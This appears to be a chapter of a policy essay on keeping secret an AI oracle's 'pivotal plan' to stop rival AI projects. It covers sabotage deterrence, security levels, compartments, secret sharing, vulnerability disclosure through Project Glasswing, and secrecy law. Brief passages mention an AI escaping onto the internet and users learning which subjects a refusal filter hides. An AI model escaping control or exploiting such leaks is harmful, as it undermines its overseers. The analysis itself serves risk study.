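*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives other reasons to doubt that states would start a war over AI. Many policymakers regard superintelligence as science fiction. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either risking nuclear war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless. But the paper adds that a state might take that risk to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. A document explaining how to shut down another country's laboratories cannot look harmless in the way ordinary AI research can, so a pivotal plan would weaken one of the main reasons for expecting restraint.

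### What rivals can see

According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), deterrence by sabotage is stable only if each side can see enough of what the other is doing and has the means to sabotage it. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states could see enough, because chips and data centres are unreliable signs of progress. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that had needed far less computing infrastructure than its American competitors. A government could miss a real threat and lose everything, or start a war over a threat that doesn't exist. Each side also has a reason to act quickly if it expects the other to attack first.

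Pivotal plans would be even harder to detect. Hendrycks has suggested that states treat fully automated AI research as a line nobody may cross, because it would involve thousands of AI systems working for months. An oracle might write a plan in an afternoon, on the same computers it uses for medical research. Spies could easily miss this, or suspect a plan that did not exist, and owners who had never asked for one would struggle to prove it. Simply running a very capable oracle might therefore frighten a rival, whatever its owners asked it.

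Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to build superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They argue that talks, inspections and gradual escalation would at least make the dangers easier to manage, and that a threat can deter people without defining exactly what would trigger it. For example, American generals have never said exactly how bad a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a way to manage large AI projects, but it helps less with a secret plan, because gradual escalation takes time and a rival might hear of the plan only days before its owners were ready to use it.

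The threat of sabotage may also fail to deter the owners. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have objected that a state loses about as much by halting its AI project to avoid sabotage as it would from the sabotage itself. Similarly, the owners of a pivotal plan would lose it for certain if they abandoned it, so they might prefer to carry it out as fast as possible.

Preventing every leak could make an attack more likely, because rivals who don't think they can steal a copy may become more desperate. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage, missile strikes would be the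 only threat left, and the situation would become dangerously unstable.

### Would a legitimate holder be less provocative?

Rivals would arguably have less to fear if a legitimate public body held the plan, and Critch partly agrees. He thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, such as when an AI escapes onto the internet or an irresponsible country builds one unsafely. But he objects to AI companies planning this, since they would be attacking their own competitors.

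An international body could reduce a rival's fears. If the rival were a member, it could watch how the others used the plan and vote against abuse. If the same rules applied to everyone, it would also lose less when its own projects stopped. These changes would lower both *h* and *A* in the condition for striking first.

Membership would not reassure a state that stayed outside, and the states most determined to keep building dangerous AI would be the least likely to join. A body that included every major power might be unable to act. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a decision, so one mistaken member can block something worthwhile. If the members removed the veto, a powerful state might fear that the others would use the plan against it.

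A single government would find it harder to reassure anyone. Patell and Guest give two reasons why a promise of restraint may not convince a rival. The risk of losing reputation or money discourages governments from breaking promises today, but it might matter little to a government that AI had made far more powerful. The government's intentions could also change if new people took office or the same people grew more ambitious. Rivals would worry about the same successors and factions that might misuse the plan from within.

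One remedy Patell and Guest discuss is for the United States to keep many of its AI chips in another country, which could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. But the United States might be able to take the chips back by force, or might by then be so rich that it no longer needed them. They also discuss weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, but rivals would need to confirm both that the weapons worked this way and that there were no ordinary ones in reserve. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about realistic cases, in which a rival is unsure whether AI can provide a decisive advantage at all. Such a rival might need only enough reassurance to make waiting look better than war.

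Some researchers at RAND would rather make countries less vulnerable. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience, which they think would deter conflict without disrupting American progress in AI. A state that expected to survive whatever its rivals' AI could do would have less reason to strike first. The owners of a forceful pivotal plan could not offer a rival this security, because the plan would succeed only if it stopped the rival's AI projects.

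An international body would also need people to hold the plan. If five governments each gave complete copies to four officials, there would be twenty holders. If each holder had a 5 per cent chance of mistakenly acting alone, the chance that at least one would do so would again be 64 per cent, unless the governments ensured that no official could use the plan without the others.

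## What protects a plan, and what does each protection leave open?

The owners of a pivotal plan can start protecting people from it before they ask the oracle for anything. The table lists the main protections in roughly the order the owners could apply them.

| Protection | What it reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Not asking for the plan | Every danger from the text | The rival projects, and anyone else who asks |
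| Asking first how hazardous the plan would be | The chance of writing a plan that does more harm than good | Clues in the forecasts |
| High security | Theft and bribery | Rediscovery, and misuse by holders |
| Compartments | The chance that one worker leaks the whole plan | Leaks of a crucial part |
| Deletion | Theft of the stored file | Anyone who can ask the oracle again |
| Splitting the plan into shares | Theft from one holder, and holders who act alone | Every danger that returns once the owners assemble the plan |
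| Warning defenders first | The harm a leak can do | Victims who cannot defend themselves in time |
| Secrecy law | Open publication | Secret sales, and people beyond the courts' reach |

### Before the question

The simplest protection is not to ask the oracle for a plan, because a plan that nobody has written cannot leak. This leaves the rival projects as dangerous as before. It also works only while everyone with access to the oracle, including future managers and intruders, refrains from asking for one.

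The owners could instead ask the oracle to forecast what would happen if it wrote the plan. Let *r*₀ be the chance of catastrophe without the plan, *r*₁ the chance with a plan that stays secret, *L* the chance of a leak and *H* the extra danger if the plan leaks. Asking for the plan then reduces the total danger only if

*r*₀ − *r*₁ > *LH*.

In the earlier example, a plan lowers the chance of catastrophe from 30 to 10 per cent. If a leak would add 30 percentage points, asking for the plan is worthwhile only when the chance of a leak is below two-thirds. Owners who face an 80 per cent chance of a leak should improve their security before asking.

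The forecasts can be hazardous too. Saying that a workable plan probably exists is already an idea hazard, and answers to further questions narrow the search. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the remaining possibilities, so twenty well-chosen questions about cost, staff and equipment could pick out one approach from about a million.

Refusals also give information away. If a filter blocks only dangerous answers, a user can find the dangerous subjects by noting which questions it refuses. A filter avoids this problem if it refuses a whole category of questions, including harmless ones. The proposed public version of the Scientist AI would refuse all questions about how agents behave.

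Owners who want a forecast could make the answer reveal less by setting a limit in advance and asking only whether the danger exceeds it. They would also need to know how the system reaches its answer, because if it drafts candidate plans to judge them, the dangerous text exists in its memory even if it only answers yes or no.

### Security levels

Once the plan exists, its owners have to protect it from theft. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, sets out five security levels for AI companies, each defined by the attackers it should stop.

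| Level | Attackers it should stop | Approximate resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
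| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

A government would probably give top priority to stealing a plan that could shut down its AI projects, so the owners would need level 5. Even that is no guarantee, because level 5 requires only a plausible claim that the system would stop most such operations. Level 4 would be risky, because RAND estimates that the most capable countries can run the operations it is meant to stop more than 100 times a year. If ten of those operations targeted the plan and each had a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 40 per cent.

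The 2024 levels were for model weights, large files that a company can keep on a few guarded servers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends them to the techniques and know-how behind AI models, which are more like a plan. Some of the most valuable insights are short enough that a spy could learn them from an overheard phone call. The researchers consulted 20 experts and listed 44 methods of attack. Six were new to this kind of secret, such as reading over an employee's shoulder or steering a conversation towards the subject. The experts worried most about spies who work through people.

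The protections become stricter at each level. At level 3, a company labels its documents by sensitivity, bans personal devices and watches for unusual staff behaviour. At level 4, it disconnects sensitive computers from outside networks, shields rooms against eavesdropping and plants false details that can identify a leaker. Employees must take holidays, partly because their absence may expose something they have been hiding. At level 5, they cannot work remotely or travel freely, and some might live on site.

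Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the highest levels to take years of preparation and perhaps government help. The owners of an oracle would therefore have to build a suitable facility before asking for the plan. Level 5 still consists largely of proposals and drafts. Nevo calls for a national effort to reach it in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, and Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first version of a standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May 2026.

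Strict security does not prevent rediscovery, and it can attract attention. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He wrote to warn Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. A laboratory that suddenly moved its staff on site might give itself away in the same way.

RAND's levels also say little about whether the people in charge deserve to be. Yudkowsky (2022), in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, set broader criteria for groups building advanced AI. Three of them bear directly on secrecy:

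- Strong operational security, which means the ability to resist spies.
- Research closure, which means that results stay inside the project unless it decides to release them.
- Trustworthy command, which means that reliable people control the project both legally and in practice.

He also wanted such a project to be committed to the common good. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he works, wrote in 2017 that it did not believe any existing project met all its criteria. That judgement is old, but the 2026 leaks suggest that even the leading companies would struggle to meet the first two. Trustworthy command guards against misuse by the people who hold the plan, which no vault can prevent, but it would be the hardest for outsiders to check.

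### Compartments

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted each worker to know only what the job required. Compartmentalizing knowledge this way can greatly reduce the chance that the whole plan leaks. Suppose, as before, that 2,000 people carry out the plan and each has a 0.2 per cent chance per year of leaking what they know. If everyone knows the whole plan, the chance that it leaks within a year is 98 per cent. If the owners divide the work among twenty groups of 100, the chance that any particular group leaks its part within a year is 18 per cent.

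Splitting a plan among several people makes it hard to steal if a thief needs most of the parts. But if one part contains the central idea, the owners should give that part to as few people as possible.

Compartments slow the work, which tempts managers to relax them. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, let his scientists discuss problems across divisions because he thought they would solve them faster. Klaus Fuchs, one of those scientists, learned enough to describe the whole bomb to Soviet intelligence.

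Ignorance can also be dangerous. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that workers at the Oak Ridge uranium plant did not know that uranium dissolved in water can start a chain reaction in smaller amounts than dry uranium. The army had kept this secret from them, and he had to explain it so they could store the material safely. People carrying out an oracle's plan might make similar mistakes if they did not know what their part was for.

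Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartments the central principle of their scheme. At level 2, staff informally share sensitive research only with those who need it. Level 3 adds named compartments with lists of members, and level 4 adds encryption between them. At level 5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. The researchers admit that this rule would especially hinder AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from several areas.

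An oracle makes compartments harder to maintain. The same researchers warn that an AI assistant with broad access to a company's files may reveal secrets to staff who aren't allowed to see them. An oracle that wrote the plan could explain any part of it to anyone who asked. The owners could restrict each group to questions about its own part, but then a worker whose step failed because of a mistake elsewhere might not get a useful answer.

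### Deletion

The owners could delete the plan and regenerate it when they needed it. RAND's scheme includes secure deletion at level 3 and copies that expire automatically at level 4. These measures protect against someone who breaks in later, if the owners also delete the rejected drafts, the backups and the record of their questions. They don't affect copies that someone has already taken or what readers remember.

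Deletion also fails if an intruder or a disloyal employee can ask the oracle again. Deleting the file still helps somewhat, because the owners must guard the oracle anyway and would have one less thing to protect. To remove the danger entirely, they would have to destroy the oracle too. They would then lose everything else it could do, and the rival projects would continue.

### Splitting the plan into shares

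Owners who want to keep the plan can arrange for no single person to have it. They would encrypt the plan and divide the key into shares, using a method Adi Shamir published in 1979. Anyone with a chosen number of shares can rebuild the key, but fewer shares reveal nothing about it.

When three shares are needed, the method uses the fact that three points determine a parabola and two do not. Suppose the key is 7. The owners choose two random numbers, say 3 and 2, and write the curve

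*f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x* + 2*x*².

Five holders each receive one value of the curve, at *x* = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. These values are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. Any three holders can work out the curve and find its value at zero, which is the key. For example, the holders of 12, 21 and 34 calculate (3 × 12) − (3 × 21) + 34 = 7. Two holders cannot do this, because many parabolas pass through their two points. Real systems use very large numbers and keep only the remainders after division by a prime, so that two shares reveal nothing about the key.

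If each of the five shares leaks independently with a probability of 10 per cent, the chance that at least three leak is

10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵ ≈ 0.9 per cent.

A single full copy with the same weakness would have a 10 per cent chance of leaking. Requiring more shares would reduce the risk further, but the owners might then lose the plan by accident. In the table, each share also has an assumed 10 per cent chance of being lost.

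| Shares needed, out of five | Chance that the plan leaks | Chance that the owners cannot rebuild it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Sharing also stops any one holder from carrying out the plan or publishing it alone, which a vote cannot do.

The 0.9 per cent figure depends on the shares leaking independently. If all five holders use the same software, and there is a 2 per cent chance that a flaw in it exposes every share, the total risk rises to about 2.8 per cent. Holders should therefore use different equipment, in different places, under different managers.

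Stolen shares also accumulate. If each share has a 10 per cent chance of leaking every year, the chance that at least three have leaked within five years is 33 per cent. The holders can prevent this by replacing all the shares each year with new ones for the same key and destroying the old ones. Old shares cannot be combined with new ones, so a thief would have to steal three in the same year. The five-year risk then falls to about 4 per cent.

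Dividing the plan protects it only until the owners assemble it for use, since everyone who reads the result could copy it. Computers can do some tasks, such as signing a message, with a divided key that is never assembled, but people have to read a plan to follow it. Division also can't protect the plan at the start, because the oracle has to write the whole plan before anyone can divide it.

### Warning defenders first

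Since secrecy may fail, the owners could also warn potential victims before anyone else learns of the danger, to reduce the harm from a leak. Anthropic attempted something like this with Project Glasswing, which it announced on 7 April with eleven other organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, 2026). They used Claude Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had an equally good model.

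Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious software flaws within about six weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version using an older model.

Repairs to open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain, have been far slower. By 22 May, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and some had asked it to send reports more slowly. By 2 November, Anthropic had a list of 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software (Anthropic, 2026). Outside firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 94 per cent of those. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to maintainers, many without an outside check, and knew that 629 of these, about 12 per cent, had been fixed.

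*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, and only 15 new ones since September. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, examined 34 of the 45 reports he had received. He judged that 19 did not describe security flaws and confirmed six as minor flaws.

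These figures leave out a large part of the project. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source work, not the repairs that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly make to their own products. Those companies have probably done better than the volunteers, because they employ people to make repairs.

A warning therefore helps only defenders who have the time and staff to act on it. It also spreads the dangerous information. By Anthropic's figures, maintainers had received reports of nearly 4,500 flaws with no known fix, and a thief could steal those reports. Wider access to the model brings similar risks. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic merged Glasswing with another programme in October to create three tiers of access. This lets in more defenders but also creates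 more accounts that intruders can use, as they did with a contractor's credentials in April.

Warning defenders would be part of any plan to make the world harder to harm. But with a forceful plan, the owners would usually have to wait until it had succeeded before warning defenders, because the warning would also alert the rival projects.

### How long a head start do defenders need?

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of when to release an AI system that can find software flaws. In the model, a laboratory gives the system to defenders first and to everyone else after a delay. The defender must find a flaw, then write, test and release a fix, and then wait about nine weeks for all users to install it. The attacker needs only to find the flaw and write an exploit. Each side attempts one step a week, and its chance of success depends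 on which AI it has.

If a step succeeds with probability κ each week, it takes 1/κ weeks on average. For Mythos Preview, the paper gives weekly probabilities of 0.31 for finding a flaw, 0.26 for writing an exploit, 0.31 for writing a fix and 0.37 for testing it. If both sides have Mythos Preview, the attacker needs on average

1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7.1 weeks,

while the defender, who always needs one more week to release the fix, takes

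1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 ≈ 10.2 weeks.

An attacker limited to the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, has probabilities of 0.22 and 0.14 and needs about 11.7 weeks. In that case, the defender releases a fix first on average.

The full model also lets the attacker work backwards from a published fix to the flaw. Giving both sides better AI made attacks more frequent and left defenders hardly better off, while giving defenders a head start made attacks less frequent. After allowing for what the laboratory would lose by delaying a public release, Landolt and colleagues calculated that the best head start for Mythos Preview was 24 weeks when there were two flaws to fix and 12 weeks when there was one.

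The case for some head start is stronger than the case for 168 days. Five simulated experts, all running on the AI model GPT-5.1, estimated the weekly probabilities from test results. When the researchers varied these estimates, some head start remained the best choice in 80 to 95 per cent of trials, but its ideal length changed considerably. The researchers also had to assume a penalty for delay.

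The model's results are too optimistic for two reasons. It includes at most three flaws at once, so its defenders never face a backlog like the one Glasswing created. It also leaves out competing laboratories. GLM 5.3, which was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits, became available to download about four months after Glasswing began, well before 168 days had passed.

The same comparison applies to a leaked plan, even though the paper is about releasing AI models. Defenders benefit from a warning if they can finish their work before someone who steals or rediscovers the information can attack. That work may take months for software and years for widely used cryptography.

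### Secrecy law

Owners could also rely on the law to deter leaks. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act makes information about nuclear weapon design secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, until the government releases it. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

The government tested this doctrine in *United States v. Progressive* (1979), when it sued to stop *The Progressive* from publishing Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb, which drew on unclassified sources and interviews. In March, a federal judge barred publication because he feared that wrongly allowing it could contribute to a nuclear war. During the case, a researcher helping the defence found a report with sensitive details of hydrogen bombs on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. In September, while the magazine was appealing, a Wisconsin newspaper printed another amateur researcher's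 letter containing similar information. The government dropped the case, and the article appeared in November. No higher court ever decided whether the doctrine is compatible with freedom of the press.

The born secret doctrine would probably cover an oracle's design for a nuclear weapon, because the Atomic Energy Act restricts such information regardless of who produced it. The doctrine would not cover a cyberattack, a method of persuasion or most new manufacturing technology. The government can classify information on other subjects, but generally only if it owns, produces or controls that information. A private company's plan on those subjects would fall outside these rules unless the company was working for the government or handed the plan over.

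The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers a wider range of technology, but it applies to patent applications. The government can order an applicant to keep an invention secret if publishing it would harm national security. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2017), a research and policy organisation, officials issued 132 new orders in the 2017 financial year, including 39 to private inventors whose work the government had no property interest in. They cancelled 28, which left 5,784 in force. The Federation reported a total of 5,792 a year later. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) puts the number of new orders at only about 50 a year, out of 600,000 applications.

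The Act would rarely cover an oracle's plan, because owners who wanted secrecy would have no reason to apply for a patent. US patents also require a human inventor, so a plan devised entirely by an AI might not qualify.

None of these laws would stop a foreign laboratory from finding and using the same plan. Leo Szilard assigned his patent on the nuclear chain reaction to the British Admiralty in 1936 to keep it secret. Three years later, Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published measurements suggesting that uranium could sustain such a reaction. Some allied countries have agreed to respect one another's secrecy orders on defence inventions, but a rival state would have no reason to do so. Even at home, these laws work mainly by punishing people after a leak. An American court could imprison Peter Williams for selling exploits to a Russian broker, but it could not recover them.

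### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

The measures that keep thieves away from a plan also keep out people who might notice a mistake or stop an abuse. This has already been a problem for Glasswing. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier objected that Anthropic was withholding the details of its findings and expecting people to trust it. He thought there was "something fishy" about the data.

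As a partial remedy, Anthropic publishes a hash of each flaw in its ledger, like the fingerprint Google published for its secret circuit. According to its *About this dashboard* (2026), the company reveals the details after the period for private repairs ends, and anyone can then check them against the hash to see whether the company has altered the finding. Until Anthropic reveals the details, outsiders cannot tell whether the flaw is real or whether two hashes describe the same one. In November the company lowered three of its published totals, mainly because it found that many of its reports were duplicates.

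The owners of a pivotal plan could publish a hash of it, but that would reveal that they had something to hide, and they might never be able to release the text. A zero-knowledge proof could confirm some technical facts about the plan, but not that using it was wise or that its owners were trustworthy.

People would have to make those judgements, and every inspector who read the plan could leak it. At the illustrative rate of 0.2 per cent per person a year, ten inspectors would add about a 10 per cent chance of a leak over five years. The owners could instead show inspectors only the list of people who hold the plan, the record of questions put to the oracle, and its forecasts. Inspectors could then object to a plan that was likely to start a war without learning how the plan worked. But they would need some assurance that the record was complete, and they would need the right to question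 the oracle themselves, because even an honest forecast could mislead them if the owners had asked the wrong question.
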